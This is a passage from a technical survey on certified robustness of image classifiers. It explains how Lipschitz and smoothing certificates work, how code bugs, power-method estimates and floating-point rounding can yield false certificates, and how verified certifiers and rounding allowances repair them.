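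*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses randomized smoothing to certify that the true label stays among the top five for 62.8% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Leino and Fredrikson object that this test needs the true label, which is unknown for a new image. They estimate that a simple adaptation to RTK robustness would take about a minute per image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a related test for attacks that replace a patch of the image. It certifies that a label stays in the top k if fewer than k classes could overtake it.

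*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a Lipschitz counterpart on ImageNet. Conformal prediction gives each label a score for how badly it fits the image. It then uses held-out images to find a threshold that the true label's score rarely exceeds, and returns every label whose score is at or below it. This set of labels contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as new images resemble the held-out ones.

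An attacker can break this guarantee by raising the true label's score above the threshold. Massena and colleagues therefore use a Lipschitz bound to calculate the most that a perturbation of size ε could have added to each score, and subtract that amount. For example, if the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, ε is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label scoring up to 0.8. The researchers report smaller sets and less computation than earlier robust methods.

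Unlike a GloRo certificate, this guarantee concerns the true label. But it holds on average over images rather than for each answer, and the returned set may change when an attacker alters the input.

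## When the certificate is false: errors in code, estimation and arithmetic

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem about real numbers. It holds if each constant K is at least as large as the true one, the program compares the logits as the formula requires, and the network computes its outputs exactly. In practice, programs estimate K, round numbers and contain mistakes. Any of these can lead a program to certify a prediction that a perturbation within ε would change.

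Tobler and colleagues found examples of false certificates in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published for GloRo Nets. Two came from programming mistakes and one from rounding.

### Faults in the reference code

One mistake makes the code underestimate the Lipschitz constant of a layer with small weights. After each round of the power method, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids dividing by zero. The added 10⁻⁹ hardly matters when the length is near 1, but it makes up most of the divisor when the length is below 10⁻⁹.

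For example, in a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round applies the weight twice, which shrinks the vector from length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1, and each further round shrinks it more. The code computed this layer's constant as 0.94 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵, so the radii it certified were about 6% too large.

An attacker can make the error much larger. In a ReLU network, halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next changes neither the predictions nor the true margin constants. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The code uses the power method for every layer except the last, so it underestimated the shrunken layer but measured the enlarged one correctly, which made the product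 far too small.

At ε = 1.58 the code reported a VRA of 98.42% for this network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified, so the true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. The reported figure looks suspicious next to the 2021 GloRo Net's 62.8%, but an attacker could presumably stop halving earlier and get a believable one. Anyone who downloaded such a model and checked it with the library would get the same false figure.

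The other mistake is in the abstain logit. The formula takes a maximum over every class except the predicted class j. The code leaves out every class whose logit equals y_j, so it also skips any class tied with j. Suppose the logits are 4.0, 4.0 and 1.0, every margin constant is 2.5 and ε is 0.5. The abstain logit should be 4.0 + 1.25 = 5.25, but the code uses only the third class and gets 2.25. It then certifies the first class, although the slightest change to the input could put the second ahead.

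If all the logits are equal, no class remains, the abstain logit becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the answer at every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a layer's outputs), an all-zero input gives all-zero logits, so the attacker needs no search. The harm is limited because the attacker gets a certificate only for the tied class that comes first in the list.

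The rounding fault appears with extremely small weights. Tobler and colleagues built a two-class network with one input and weights of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest magnitude that float32, the usual 32-bit format, stores at full precision. To find the distance between the weights, the code squares their difference, which gives about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, and float32 rounds this to zero. The code therefore computed a margin constant of 0 and certified every output at every radius, even at x = 0, where the prediction changes.

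Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming mistakes to the developers. No fix appears in their paper or on Leino and colleagues' page for the *gloro* package, which lists release 1.1.1. Unless a test shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that the mistakes remain. Excluding class j by its position in the list instead of its score would fix the tie mistake. Tobler and colleagues consider the library good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

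### Why the power method estimates too low

Even a correct power method doesn't give a sound constant. Its estimate is the length of Wv divided by the length of v, where v is the vector it has reached. The spectral norm is the largest such ratio, so the estimate is too low unless v points exactly in the direction that W stretches most.

The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has spectral norm 6.7082. Suppose a two-class network multiplies its input by this matrix, and its last layer makes the margin 4.743(x₁ + x₂). The margin then changes by up to 6.7082 per unit of distance in the input, so at a point where the margin is 2, the decision boundary is 0.298 away.

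With the starting vector v = (1, 0), the estimate before any iteration is 5, which gives a radius of 0.4. A program that stopped there would certify the point at ε = 0.35, but a perturbation of length 0.3 can change the prediction.

Some starting vectors never lead to the right answer. The direction this matrix stretches most is (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to it, and one round turns (1, −1) into (5, −5), which still points in the direction of (1, −1). The estimate therefore stays at 2.236 however many rounds the program runs, and the resulting radius is three times too large. A random starting vector will almost never be exactly perpendicular to (1, 1), but a proof of soundness cannot rely on this.

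Errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is about 11% too large.

By default, the *gloro* library runs the power method to convergence at the end of training. Users who turn this off have to call a function to do it before certifying. Convergence makes the remaining error tiny, but the estimate is still not an upper bound.

### Gram iteration

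A sound constant needs a method that approaches the norm from above. One candidate is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is never smaller than the largest of them. But it is too loose on its own. On the networks tested in Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), it overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and the combined excess across all layers would have ruled out every certificate.

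Gram iteration, published in 2023, tightens this bound. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, each singular value has been raised to the power 2ⁿ, so the largest accounts for almost all of the Frobenius norm. The program then computes that norm and takes the square root n times.

The matrix above has Frobenius norm √50, or 7.0711. After one round the matrix has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and Frobenius norm 45.277, so the bound is the square root of that, 6.7288. After two rounds the rows are (1025, 1000) and (1000, 1025), and the bound is 6.7083. The table compares the two methods at the point with margin 2.

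| Rounds | Power method: estimate | Radius | Gram iteration: bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 0.4000 | 7.0711 | 0.2828 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 0.2998 | 6.7288 | 0.2972 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 0.2982 | 6.7083 | 0.2981 |
| Exact value | 6.7082 | 0.2981 | 6.7082 | 0.2981 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only Gram iteration can be stopped early without producing false certificates. Stopping early makes its radius too small, so the network loses some certificates.

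### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The Dafny program of Tobler and colleagues bounds the layers' norms by Gram iteration and computes the margin constants from these bounds, once per network. It then checks each output's margins against the constants.

Dafny checks both stages against written specifications. For the constants, it proves that each computed value is an upper bound on how fast a margin can change between any two inputs. For the check, it proves that if the logits for an input are certified, the network is locally robust at ε for that input. The proof assumes a few standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration relies on.

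The program computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The entries grow quickly under Gram iteration, so after each round the program rescales the matrix, cuts every entry to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound.

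On the network with extremely small weights, the program's constant was 7.3 × 10⁻¹², about 10²⁶ times the true value. The overestimate is safe, and the program does not certify the input at the decision boundary even for ε = 0.

The program handles networks of dense layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms. Tobler and colleagues trained three such networks with the GloRo method and computed the constants on a laptop.

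| Data set | ε | Hidden layers | Clean accuracy | VRA, original GloRo code | VRA, Dafny program | Time to compute constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 12 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 8 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The two VRA columns differ by at most 0.22 points, so the faults in the original code barely affect normally trained networks. The faults matter when someone chooses the weights or inputs to exploit them.

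The low verified figures on CIFAR-10 are due to the network, not the certifier. The CHORD LiResNet's VRA is more than twice as high at the same radius. Tobler and colleagues suggest that dense ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this data set.

### When the network itself rounds

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers. Rounding makes the output change in small steps, so two arbitrarily close inputs can give outputs that differ by a fixed amount. A network running in floating point therefore has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, and enlarging K cannot repair the certificate.

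Global bounds usually overestimate steepness, which might have left enough room to absorb rounding errors. Murray, who co-wrote the Dafny paper, tested this on the paper's three networks and found false certificates for all of them, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He found no false certificates when he searched around certified test images at the usual radii, using only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

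An attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it with another bias in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged and the margins almost unchanged. But float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. The output layer multiplies many of these rounded values by its weights and adds the products, which introduces further errors.

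The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and real-arithmetic certification still passed 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within ε of the original that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss false certificates.

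### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant K of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. For each rival class, the computed margin at x has to satisfy

margin − K·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

E_x bounds how far rounding can move the margin at x, and E_ball bounds how far it can move the margin at any point within ε of x. Both are needed because the argument starts from a rounded margin at x, applies the Lipschitz bound to the exact network, and ends with a rounded margin at another point.

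In the earlier three-class example, the margin is 1.4, K is 2.5 and ε is 0.5, so the margin exceeds Kε by 0.15. The certificate would still hold if each allowance were 0.05, but the program would have to abstain if each were 0.1.

The program computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by at most roughly its spectral norm and adds rounding errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

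This certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The table shows its results at float32 for six dense networks trained with the GloRo method. HIGGS is a two-class particle physics data set, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Data set | ε | VRA, real arithmetic | VRA, allowing for rounding | VRA, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
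| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The last column applies to models tested before deployment. The program also runs the network in float64, a more precise format, and measures how far the float32 values differ from the float64 values instead of assuming the worst case.

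The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where more than half of the VRA is lost without the measurements. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the room for them shrinks as ε does. A CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 29, which is 207 times its ε. The ratio is 35 for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture and loses less than one point, so network size and depth are not the cause.

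Murray also computes the constants much faster by running Gram iteration in float64. He tracks the rounding error and adds it to the bound. For the large input layer of the CIFAR-10 network, he iterates on a 512 × 512 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one, which gives the same norm. Computing this network's constants took 19.5 seconds, compared with 19 hours in exact fractions, and the two sets of constants agree to within a few parts in 10¹¹. Certifying an image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

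Some other methods lose far more VRA when they allow for rounding. Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, a tool that tracks ranges of possible values through the network. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's VRA fell from 41.3% in real arithmetic to 3.0% at float32, even though his count of its rounding errors favored ERAN and it covered a smaller set of perturbations.

Neither certifier is fully verified. The Dafny proof covers the certifier's code but assumes that the network computes without rounding. Murray proved his mathematics in Rocq, another proof system, for a network that does round, but he wrote the certifier in ordinary Python, so a mistake in that program could produce a false certificate.

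### The distance to current networks

The largest network that Tobler and colleagues certified has about 1.8 million weights, and the HIGGS network in Murray's tests has about 4 million. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion, and its design also falls outside both proofs. Its shifts and absolute values involve no rounding, but its final pooling step takes square roots, which do. LiResNets use MinMax, which acts on pairs of values, while Murray's theory assumes activations that act on one value at a time. Murray expects convolutions to fit with little change, as long as a program can compute upper bounds on their norms.

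Low-precision arithmetic is a larger obstacle. The rounding bounds become useless when n·u reaches about 1, where n is the number of terms a layer adds for each output and u is the format's largest relative rounding error. Murray's certifier certified no test images at float16, where u = 1/2,048. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with u = 1/256. The widest version adds 5,792 terms, so n·u is about 23.

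A network trained in bfloat16 can run in float32, which stores every bfloat16 weight exactly and where n·u is only about 0.0003. Some accelerators also sum 16-bit products in 32 bits, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves the analysis of this to future work.

LipNeXt's certificates also depend on K_h being 1, but finite precision leaves its weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. If every matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the 96 matrix multiplications in its 32 blocks could raise K_h to about 1.10, and the reported radii could be 10% too large. Running Gram iteration on the trained matrices would replace the assumed value with a computed upper bound, without retraining.
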